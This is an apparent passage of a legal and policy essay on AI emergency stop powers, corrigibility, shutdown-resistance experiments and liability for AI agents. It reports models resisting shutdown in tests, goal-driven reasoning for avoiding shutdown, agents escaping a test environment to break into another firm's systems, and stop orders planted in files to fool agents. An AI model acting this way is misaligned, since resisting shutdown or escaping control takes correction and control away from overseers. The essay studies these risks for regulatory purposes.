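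Perez proposes stricter conditions for emergency orders. Each order should identify the activity to stop, limit the disruption to other users and state its reasons. It should expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. It should set out the conditions for restarting the system and name who may certify that the company has met them. The people affected should be able to get a prompt review. Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June what was wrong with Fable 5 and what Anthropic had to fix.

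The expiry date lets an agency act on weak evidence without imposing a long shutdown. Suppose that stopping a model costs its users $10 million a day, and that leaving it running would cause $2 billion of damage if the agency's fears are correct. A stop is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the damage the stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of the stop. A three-day stop costs $30 million, so a 2% chance of danger justifies it. A 90-day stop costs $900 million and requires a chance above 45%. These figures are invented, and officials will rarely know the probability precisely, but the calculation supports a low standard of evidence for the first few days and a much higher one for an extension.

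Older American laws divide the power in a similar way. A workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the factory, and the labour secretary has to ask a court to order it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue an emergency order if a lawsuit is impracticable, but the order lasts for at most sixty days. Courts are too slow to stop an AI agent that acts in seconds, so the Clean Air Act is a better model for AI. Congress could, for example, let an agency stop a system immediately for three days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

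Perez would also extend the emergency power to firms that supply AI companies, such as cloud providers and services that host models. No law in the survey covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on. An order to a cloud provider could halt an agent whose owner is unknown or refuses to act. It could also cut off other customers on the same servers, so Perez's requirement to limit disruption would matter even more.

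Preparation can reduce the harm from both mistakes. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the department consider requiring companies to be able to switch dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A hospital could prepare similarly by having its nurses regularly practise triage without the software. It could then suspend the software on suspicion alone, with less harm if the suspicion, or a government order, turned out to be wrong.

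## Corrigibility: whether the system accepts correction

A stop order is easier to carry out when the system does not resist it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum requirements for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other systems. For example, an agent that passes work to a second agent must make sure that people can stop the second one too.

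*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The second condition matters because an agent can make a stop button useless by persuading the overseer that nothing is wrong.

### Why a goal is a reason to keep running

Suppose an employer gives its recruiting agent the goal of filling twenty nursing posts by Friday. If someone shuts the agent down on Wednesday, the posts stay empty. An agent that plans well enough to foresee this has a reason to avoid the shutdown, although nobody programmed it to protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal would give an agent the same reason to avoid being shut down.

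The reasoning also applies to changes of goal. If the employer decides it wants five excellent nurses instead of twenty adequate ones, the agent will evaluate the change against its current goal of twenty, and by that standard the change is a mistake.

Soares and colleagues doubt that penalising an agent for resisting correction works, because a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the designers' definition of deception does not cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They would prefer an agent that has no reason to resist.

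Choosing a reward for shutting down is also difficult. Suppose finishing the job is worth 100 points to the agent, there is an even chance of someone pressing the stop button, and the agent loses 5 points for interfering with the button. If shutting down earns 60 points, leaving the button alone is worth 80 on average, but blocking it is worth 95. If shutting down earns 130, leaving the button alone is worth 115 on average, but getting someone to press it is worth 125, so the agent might misbehave until its alarmed programmers pressed it. Only a reward close to 100 removes both incentives, but an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it when it breaks.

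*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises one mathematical version of the argument that most goals favour survival. It objects that counting the possible goals under which an agent would avoid shutdown reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may have several goals at once. If the recruiting agent also gives weight to what its employer wants, a request to stop gives it a reason to stop. How strong that reason is depends on the agent's training, which the general argument does not cover.

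### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would gain by not disabling its off switch. In the paper's model, the machine tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is worth more because the person has information that the machine lacks.

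If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, they allow the good action 1 − *e* of the time and the bad one *e* of the time. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*, which is more than the 4 points from ignoring the person only if *e* is below one third. The machine should wait if the person errs a quarter of the time (5 points against 4), but does better to ignore them if they err 40% of the time (3.2 against 4).

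The result is less reassuring when the machine is more confident, because the person must then be more accurate for waiting to be worthwhile. If the action has a 98% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 4% of the time. The overseers in most of the experiments described earlier would not have met that standard. If the machine is completely certain that the action is good, any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

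Sometimes a system is right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the machine itself decides whether to defer, and it could wrongly treat a competent adult like the toddler.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes one reason a system's estimate of a person's reliability may be wrong. Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them reply that the two can't be compared. Someone forced to choose may pick differently on different days. The system interprets this inconsistency as unreliability, which weakens its reason to defer to that person.

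Soares and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the off-switch game assumes the programmers specified the right goal. Suppose they tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The machine doesn't know what satisfies people most, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to maximise satisfaction, not about whether it should.

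### What the theorems prove

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that satisfy fairly ordinary conditions, such as having consistent preferences and planning ahead. According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. "Prefer" here describes how an agent acts and does not imply that it has feelings.

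The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one of these preferences. A good recruiting agent distinguishes between slightly better and slightly worse shortlists, so it will seldom treat finishing the work and shutting down as equally good. According to the third theorem, an agent that values future results is willing to give something up now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. An agent in charge of a year's hiring might spend a day in January preventing a review of its work in June.

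Under the theorems, an agent is certain to leave the shutdown button alone only if it breaks at least one of the conditions. The theorems do not show that any existing system resists shutdown. In later work, Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, while still preferring better results to worse ones over the same length of time. Researchers have tried this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Thorstad argues that the method greatly reduces performance, because an agent with no preference about how long it runs may stop early when a little more time would have let it achieve much more.

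Thorstad also thinks that the first theorem fails to account for the request to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that something may be wrong, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes will treat disobedience as a bad result in itself. Thorstad concludes that the theorems do not show that an agent would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of arguments about human extinction, but a regulator also has smaller harms to worry about. An agent that heeds a warning of catastrophe might still finish sending 280 rejection letters after a recruiter tells it to stop.

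Benavoli and colleagues examined how large a penalty for disobedience would have to be. For a single job worth at most 10 points, a penalty of 11 is enough. But if the agent has a thousand such jobs waiting, ignoring one shutdown command could gain it 10,000 points. A long enough list of jobs will outweigh any finite penalty, much as a big enough company could afford to ignore the daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act. An infinite penalty fails because infinity plus 3 is the same as infinity plus 5, so the agent could no longer tell a good shortlist from a bad one.

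Their solution is to rank the goals. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown command, and considers how well they do the job only to break ties, so no number of jobs can outweigh the command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no single reward score can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every situation, and proposes separate, strictly ranked safety goals.

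Strict ranking works better for a shutdown rule than for most other rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that put "do not kill" strictly first could never drive to fetch coffee. "Stop when told" is clearer, as long as stopping is safe. Benavoli and colleagues compare shutdown to switching off an autopilot, which requires either a qualified pilot or a way to bring the aircraft into a safe state. They leave open how to build the ranking into a real system. This is difficult because developers train today's language models on examples and do not write out their goals as a formula.

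### How often models resist

In tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down, and in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

Rates of shutdown resistance vary widely with the test. In experiments designed to put models under pressure, some resisted shutdown or took other harmful steps to avoid it in 79% to 97% of runs, according to Perez. In a set of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, less often than they acted to save effort (26%). Perez made this comparison across separate studies, and nobody knows the rate in ordinary use. A more common problem in realistic settings is drift, in which an agent takes a series of steps that each look reasonable but end in a violation. In one study, a simple monitor caught about 95% of these violations before they happened, on average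 nearly four steps ahead.

Newer models do better still when they can check who is giving the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents' programming work and let seven models verify that the requests were genuine. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers' work. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the benchmarks. In the real sessions, four of the seven models always complied.

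The models that carried on seldom gave survival as a reason. They more often cited the need to finish or submit their work, or said the request looked suspicious. In the real sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some failures in those sessions were probably misunderstandings, since almost a fifth came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Even a low failure rate matters to a company with many agents, because if it orders 10,000 of them to stop and 1.4% do not, 140 are still running.

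It is less clear how much better instructions would reduce resistance to shutdown. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, telling models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that confusion caused much of the resistance. Perez is more worried that most models in the first experiment resisted more when the instruction was in the developer's standing orders, which are supposed to outrank the user's messages.

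An employer should give an AI agent clear instructions, which take little effort and usually work, but it should also be able to cut off the agent's accounts. Training may have made models more likely to comply. In Biyani and colleagues' trials, Grok 4.6 failed to comply at most 0.4% of the time on any set of tasks, although this was a different test from the one Grok 4 did badly on.

### Where the law touches corrigibility

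The EU's rules on high-risk systems come closest to requiring corrigibility in a non-binding part of the AI Act, recital 73. The recital says that systems should have constraints they cannot override, but this concerns control, because a system that kept trying and failing to remove the constraints would still comply. It also says that systems should respond to their human operator, which is closer to corrigibility.

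The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models relate more directly to corrigibility. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, helps developers show that they comply with those rules. It defines loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists a model's resistance to having its goals changed as one possible source. Developers who sign the code must assess this risk and keep it at an acceptable level. Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign.

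The code's definition depends on what people can do, so it does not match corrigibility exactly. A developer that can always cut a model's power has not lost control of it, even if the model resists correction. But if thieves copy a perfectly corrigible model and run it on their own servers, the developer has lost control of that copy.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) notes that most definitions concern control over the AI, and proposes an even broader one, in which control means being able to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. A hospital that can switch off its triage software at any time has kept control under the code's definition. If its nurses can no longer manage without the software, the hospital has lost some control under the paper's definition. The paper's definition describes the hospital's problem better, but it would be hard to enforce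 because it covers almost any kind of dependence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within fifteen days. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, now uses much the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

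Both laws set a high threshold for reporting. A model that openly ignores its developer's order to stop, without hurting or deceiving anyone, would not normally trigger a report. The July incident is a harder case. Nobody is known to have been injured, so it would have to qualify under the provision on deception. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to evade its controls. The dispute would then be about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the episode showed about the risk of catastrophe.

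None of these texts requires developers to make a model corrigible. The code comes closest because, under it, developers should not release a model unless they can keep the risk of loss of control acceptable. But corrigibility is only one way to reduce that risk.

### What two developers ask of their models

Developers have gone further in their own policies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to avoid retraining or shutdown, even if it is convinced that resisting would be right. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without being aware of it.

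OpenAI based its approach on models following instructions, under a chain of command that ran from OpenAI through developers to users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The *Model Spec* (2025) also told models not to adopt self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own.

The October 2026 revision relies more on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, models should serve what people value, and treat instructions as "ordinarily" the clearest signal of that. This makes sense for a vague request but would be risky for a stop order, because an agent could reason that its employer cares more about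 filling twenty posts than about the literal command to stop. The provision on human oversight should prevent that reading, but a strict ranking of the kind Benavoli and colleagues propose would rule it out.

Anthropic expects Claude to have ethical views but forbids it to enforce them against its overseers. OpenAI has instead tried to give its models fewer aims of their own, although the latest version of its guidelines leaves them more to interpret. Despite this difference, the results so far look similar. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could verify the request, each failed to comply in at most 0.3% of trials on any set of tasks.

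These policies are promises about how a model should respond to a stop order, and the companies can rewrite them at will. Perez points out that no leading developer's safety framework commits the developer to designing models that can be interrupted, or provides for halting a model that is already running.

### Oversight without corrigibility, and the reverse

The table shows the four possible combinations of oversight and corrigibility for a recruiting agent.

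| | The agent is corrigible | The agent is not corrigible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Oversight present** | A recruiter notices that the agent rejects older nurses and changes its criteria. The agent applies the new ones. | The recruiter changes the criteria and the agent changes them back. She sees this in the logs and closes its account. |
| **Oversight absent** | The agent would accept new criteria, but nobody has looked at its work since the manager left. It goes on rejecting older nurses. | The agent restores its old criteria after every update, and nobody reads the logs that would reveal it. |

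Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act can bring an employer's use of an agent under effective human oversight (the top row). They do much less to make the agent accept correction (the left-hand column), which depends mainly on how the developer trained the underlying model. A regulator that can check only one of the two should start with oversight. The recruiter in the top right-hand cell has a serious problem, but she knows about it and has a control outside the agent. The agent in the bottom left-hand cell would accept correction, but that doesn't help when nobody is overseeing it.

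This order of priorities holds only while the outside control works. If an agent can copy itself to another server or talk the recruiter out of closing its account, seeing the problem is no longer enough, and corrigibility becomes more important.

### Corrigible to whom?

An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. One agent in the previous section, for example, readily accepted correction from a stranger using its owner's name.

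Biyani and colleagues measured this problem by removing the means of verifying a request. They sent the models ordinary stop requests and, separately, hid a false order to stop in files and search results that the models read while working. A model should ignore an order it finds in a spreadsheet, because anyone could have put it there. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Model | Did not comply with an ordinary stop request | Stopped for a planted one |
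| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The models that stopped most readily for ordinary requests were generally also the easiest to fool with planted orders, so some of what looks like resistance is caution. On this set of tasks, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of the unsigned requests, but it complied with all of them when it could check the signature. Thirty-two planted orders per model are too few for a precise ranking. Even so, a law that requires a stop function should also require a reliable way to prove who is using it. Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention such proof, so an employer could comply with its wording by installing a stop command that any job applicant could trigger with text hidden in a CV.

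Verifying who gave an order does not establish whether that person ought to be in charge. Under Anthropic's constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive, but it should still not deceive anyone or resist shutdown. Because the rule never allows resistance, a thief can still try to retrain it.

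### An owner who orders a crime

The legitimate owner may also misuse the system. Suppose the employer tells its agent to reject every nurse over fifty and delete the records. A corrigible agent can refuse, because refusing a task is different from resisting correction. But the employer can then treat the refusal as a fault and retrain the agent or replace it with a more compliant one, and a fully corrigible agent would allow this.

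Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues address this danger in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owner but not to the law. A human official may refuse or report a criminal order, partly from fear of prison, and rulers who want to break the law have always had to find enough people willing to help. Obedient agents would remove that obstacle. *Law-Following AI* therefore proposes that developers design agents that refuse to break at least the most important laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, whatever their owners tell them. The law could give agents duties without giving them rights or treating them as persons. The proposal is most urgent for agents that work for governments, because these could help officials seize power or persecute opponents.

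Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes nearly the opposite position in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Harms wants AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world should be. He argues that as an AI improves itself, any values of its own will become distorted, even ones that people agree with, and could eventually lead it to seize power. A built-in commitment to the law would presumably count as such a value. The difficulty is that the AI's conduct would then depend entirely on its operators, so it would help the employer who wants to reject older nurses.

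Law-following also has practical problems. Lawyers disagree about whether a bank clerk who refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants has made a real decision, and an agent would have to settle such questions in seconds. Employers would stop using an agent that refused whenever the law was unclear, but one that went ahead in those cases would offer little protection. The agent also has to determine whose law applies when the employer, the applicant and the server are in three different countries. In a dictatorship, a law-following agent would help to enforce the dictator's laws, without the reluctance that sometimes stops human officials from enforcing them.

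A narrower version avoids most of the uncertainty. Soldiers must refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, but may generally presume that other orders are lawful. An agent could follow the same rule, refusing to delete records that an investigator has demanded but leaving a borderline question about selection criteria to the employer and the courts. Refusing a clearly criminal order gives an agent much less power than deciding for itself what the law requires, though this rule would not solve the problem of unjust laws.

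The hardest conflict arises when the shutdown is unlawful. Suppose the employer orders the agent to shut down so that it cannot give the investigator its records. If the agent put obeying the law above accepting shutdown, it would have a reason to resist, and a mistaken agent could use the same reasoning to resist a proper order. It would be safer for the law to restrict what an agent does while it is running but never justify resisting shutdown. The investigator's access to the records needs to be protected in another way, for example by requiring the employer to keep the agent's logs on a system that neither the employer nor the agent can erase.

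## Who answers for what the system does

An AI agent that destroys records on its employer's orders cannot pay a fine or go to prison. It is not a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and duties, own property and be sued. The law treats it as a tool and attributes its actions to a person or firm, which has to answer for them.

Companies, cities and ships can all be legal persons, as Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. On the dominant theory, anything becomes a legal person once the law gives it rights or duties. A legislature could therefore make an AI system a legal person if it thought this would be useful.

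### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, partly because manufacturers could use the status to escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed it. An expert group appointed by the Commission concluded in 2019 that people and existing legal entities could be held responsible for the harm, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

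The experts had a good point about manufacturers, because an electronic person with €10,000 can pay only €10,000 in damages, however much harm it does. A firm could put its riskiest software into an electronic person with almost no money, unless the law also required insurance, as the Parliament suggested.

Four US states have passed laws on legal personhood for AI. Idaho's, from 2022, provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's, from 2024, bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislature considered a similar ban in 2023 but passed only a general definition of "person" for interpreting its statutes. In April 2026, Tennessee passed a law excluding AI, software and any type of machine from its definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

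Other states have only bills. Oklahoma's passed the House 94 to 2 but then stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Missouri's last recorded step was a referral in March. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", but Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected no AI rules from the state before its December deadline.

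Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wanted to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". A ban on personhood rules out that excuse but does not settle which company is liable. In Mobley's case, Workday and the employers are all legal persons, and the dispute is about which of them is responsible for the rejections. Missouri's bill is more useful here because it would make the people behind the system, including developers and deployers, responsible for the harm, according to LegiPlex's *Missouri House Bill HB1746* (2026).

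The bans also have a loophole, because a company can own property and sign contracts even if an AI agent makes all its decisions. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's law conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI.

Declaring AI nonsentient does nothing for accountability, since owners pay for the damage their dogs do even though dogs are sentient. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises bills that make this declaration for settling an open scientific question without an expiry date or a review procedure. It also reports that an animal rights group has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

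### An airline's chatbot and a search engine's summary

Courts have applied the rule of attribution without a special statute. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied on time. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

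British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded C$650.88 in damages.

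The tribunal still based its decision on negligence, holding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This was easy to conclude because the airline had given no information about how the chatbot worked. An airline that could prove months of careful testing might have had a stronger defence. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

A German court went further in 2026. Two Munich publishing companies found that when someone searched for their online shop along with the word for "scam", Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, said the shop was known for dubious practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word, and the summary had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of these statements or face a fine of up to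 €250,000 for each violation.

German law generally requires a search engine to act against other people's content only once it knows of an obvious violation. But the court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the algorithms. The publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the false claims. They did not have to prove that Google was at fault to get an order of this kind.

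Each company argued that people could have checked what its system told them. Air Canada pointed to the correct policy elsewhere on its site, and Google pointed to the links beside its summary. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The Munich court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which the publisher is liable even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

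German law on this question is not settled. Google has said that it will appeal the Munich ruling, according to Security Management. Four days after that ruling, a Berlin court refused to attribute AI search summaries to the operator in a trademark and unfair competition case, because users understand that the content comes from other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the two rulings. The Berlin court's reasoning is weak when a summary makes a claim that no other website contains. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as agreeing with the Munich court, and the Hamm case can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

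### An order for 90,000 eggs

Harm is harder to attribute when an AI agent makes contracts. Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to buy its food. The hotel needs 3,000 eggs, or 100 trays, but the agent misreads the supplier's form and orders 3,000 trays. That is 90,000 eggs, for €18,000 instead of €600. Nobody at the hotel wanted that many eggs, but the supplier has already delivered them. At least four areas of law could decide who bears the loss.

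The first is agency law, which covers people who make contracts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The principal is bound by what it authorised and by what it led the other side to believe it had authorised. Software can't be an agent in this sense because it is not a person, but whoever uses it can still be bound in the same way. Most US states have a statute under which a contract can be valid even if no individual reviewed what the software did. The hotel gave its AI agent an account with no spending limit and paid for all the agent's earlier orders, so the hotel will probably have to pay for this one.

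A company whose software places a mistaken order can get out of the contract if someone at the supplier noticed the mistake and kept quiet. This rule is hard to apply when software also takes the order. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the programmer on the winning side had known, and found he had not known that the other side would be trading by mistake.

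If there is no valid contract, the supplier might sue the hotel for negligence. American courts often use a test named after Judge Learned Hand, under which a firm is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size (*B* < *P* × *L*). Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this test to AI. Suppose that setting a spending limit costs €50 of a manager's time, and that having no limit creates a 1% chance of losing €17,400. The expected loss is €174, which is more than €50, so the hotel was negligent under this test. But many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses like the supplier's.

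Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. An AI agent is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach, so a court or legislature would have to extend the rule to cover it. The European Commission's 2019 expert group recommended doing so where a firm uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper. If a hotel's AI agent confused eggs with trays, the hotel would then be liable for any resulting wrong to the supplier, however well it had tested the software, because a clerk who made the same mistake would have been careless. The comparison with a clerk becomes less useful as systems improve, because an AI agent may outperform any clerk overall and still make mistakes that no clerk would.

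Finally, the hotel could try to recover its money from the agent's maker. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the maker liable for a defect even if it was not careless. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It does not cover a hotel's bill for eggs, so the hotel would have to rely on its contract with the maker, which may well limit what the maker owes.

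| Ground | Who bears the loss on the eggs | Does careful oversight protect the defendant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency law | The hotel, unless the supplier knew of the mistake | No, if the order seemed authorised |
| Negligence | The hotel, if it was careless and the law allows the claim | Yes |
| Vicarious liability | The hotel, if the law extends the rule to AI and the supplier suffered a wrong | No |
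| Product liability | Not the maker, because the loss is purely financial | Not if the product was defective |

Supervising its agent directly benefits the hotel only when liability is based on negligence. The other grounds give the hotel a reason to prevent bad orders by whatever method works best, which here is a spending limit rather than a clerk who reads every order.

Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, point out that harm from such agents rarely has a single cause. The hotel's instructions may have been ambiguous, the model may have misread the form, and another firm may have built the connection between them. They argue that legal duties should follow from the decision to let an agent act without review, and that the firms involved should agree in advance how to divide responsibility. This would help the supplier, who knows which hotel ordered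 the eggs but not which companies built the hotel's software.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the firm behind it.

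In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to a reconstruction by Chiodo and colleagues, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but spent most of the remaining time classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left and warned the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left, about the time a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down and was reportedly streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge.

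The driver was partly to blame, since US crash investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or brake. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, leaving the driver with nothing to do. Uber relied on the driver to stay vigilant, though people are known to lose vigilance when there is seldom anything to spot.

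In Htin's example, a social worker who overrides a child-welfare algorithm before a tragedy gets the blame for ignoring the data, while one who follows it gets the blame for any bias in its advice. Social workers face this blame even though they did not design the algorithm.

A duty to have people oversee a system can make this worse. Suppose the triage nurse in the earlier example is busy and confirms the software's low urgency level, and the woman with the aching jaw has a heart attack in the waiting room. The software's maker can say that its instructions told nurses to check every level. The hospital can say that it trained the nurse and gave her authority to change the level. Both can use the oversight duty to show that they did their part, so responsibility moves from the maker to the hospital and then to the nurse.

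Under the new Product Liability Directive, the maker of defective software owes the patient full compensation even if the nurse's mistake contributed to the harm. A warning in the instructions does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker can still argue that software that is sometimes wrong is not defective if a professional is supposed to check it, and courts have not yet decided how far to accept that argument.

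Htin proposes three duties to return the burden to the firms. Deployers would have to design the human's job around what people can do, for example by having a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score, and by training staff on the system's failures. Developers would have to show that people can oversee their product. If the system caused an unexplained harm, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard. Both deployers and developers would have to monitor the system and report failures. Htin relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can make a system easier to interpret once, whereas thousands of users would each have to work out how to use an opaque one.

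The presumption is the most valuable part of this proposal, but the exception could leave it with little effect. A developer might follow every step of a risk-management standard and still sell software whose errors no nurse can spot. A better condition would be that nurses had caught most of the errors deliberately planted in the developer's own trials.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and nothing has replaced it, according to Bauer (2026) in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

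The Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It gives claimants a right to evidence, and a court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or the link is likely. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so earlier products remain under a 1985 directive.

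An injured patient can use these rules, but a job applicant in Mobley's position cannot, because discrimination alone is not a kind of damage that the directive covers. He would have to rely on national discrimination law or claim damages under the GDPR. The AI Act would add little. The Munich court observed that the Act only lets people like the publishers complain to a regulator, and leaves their other remedies to existing law.

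### Whether paying is enough

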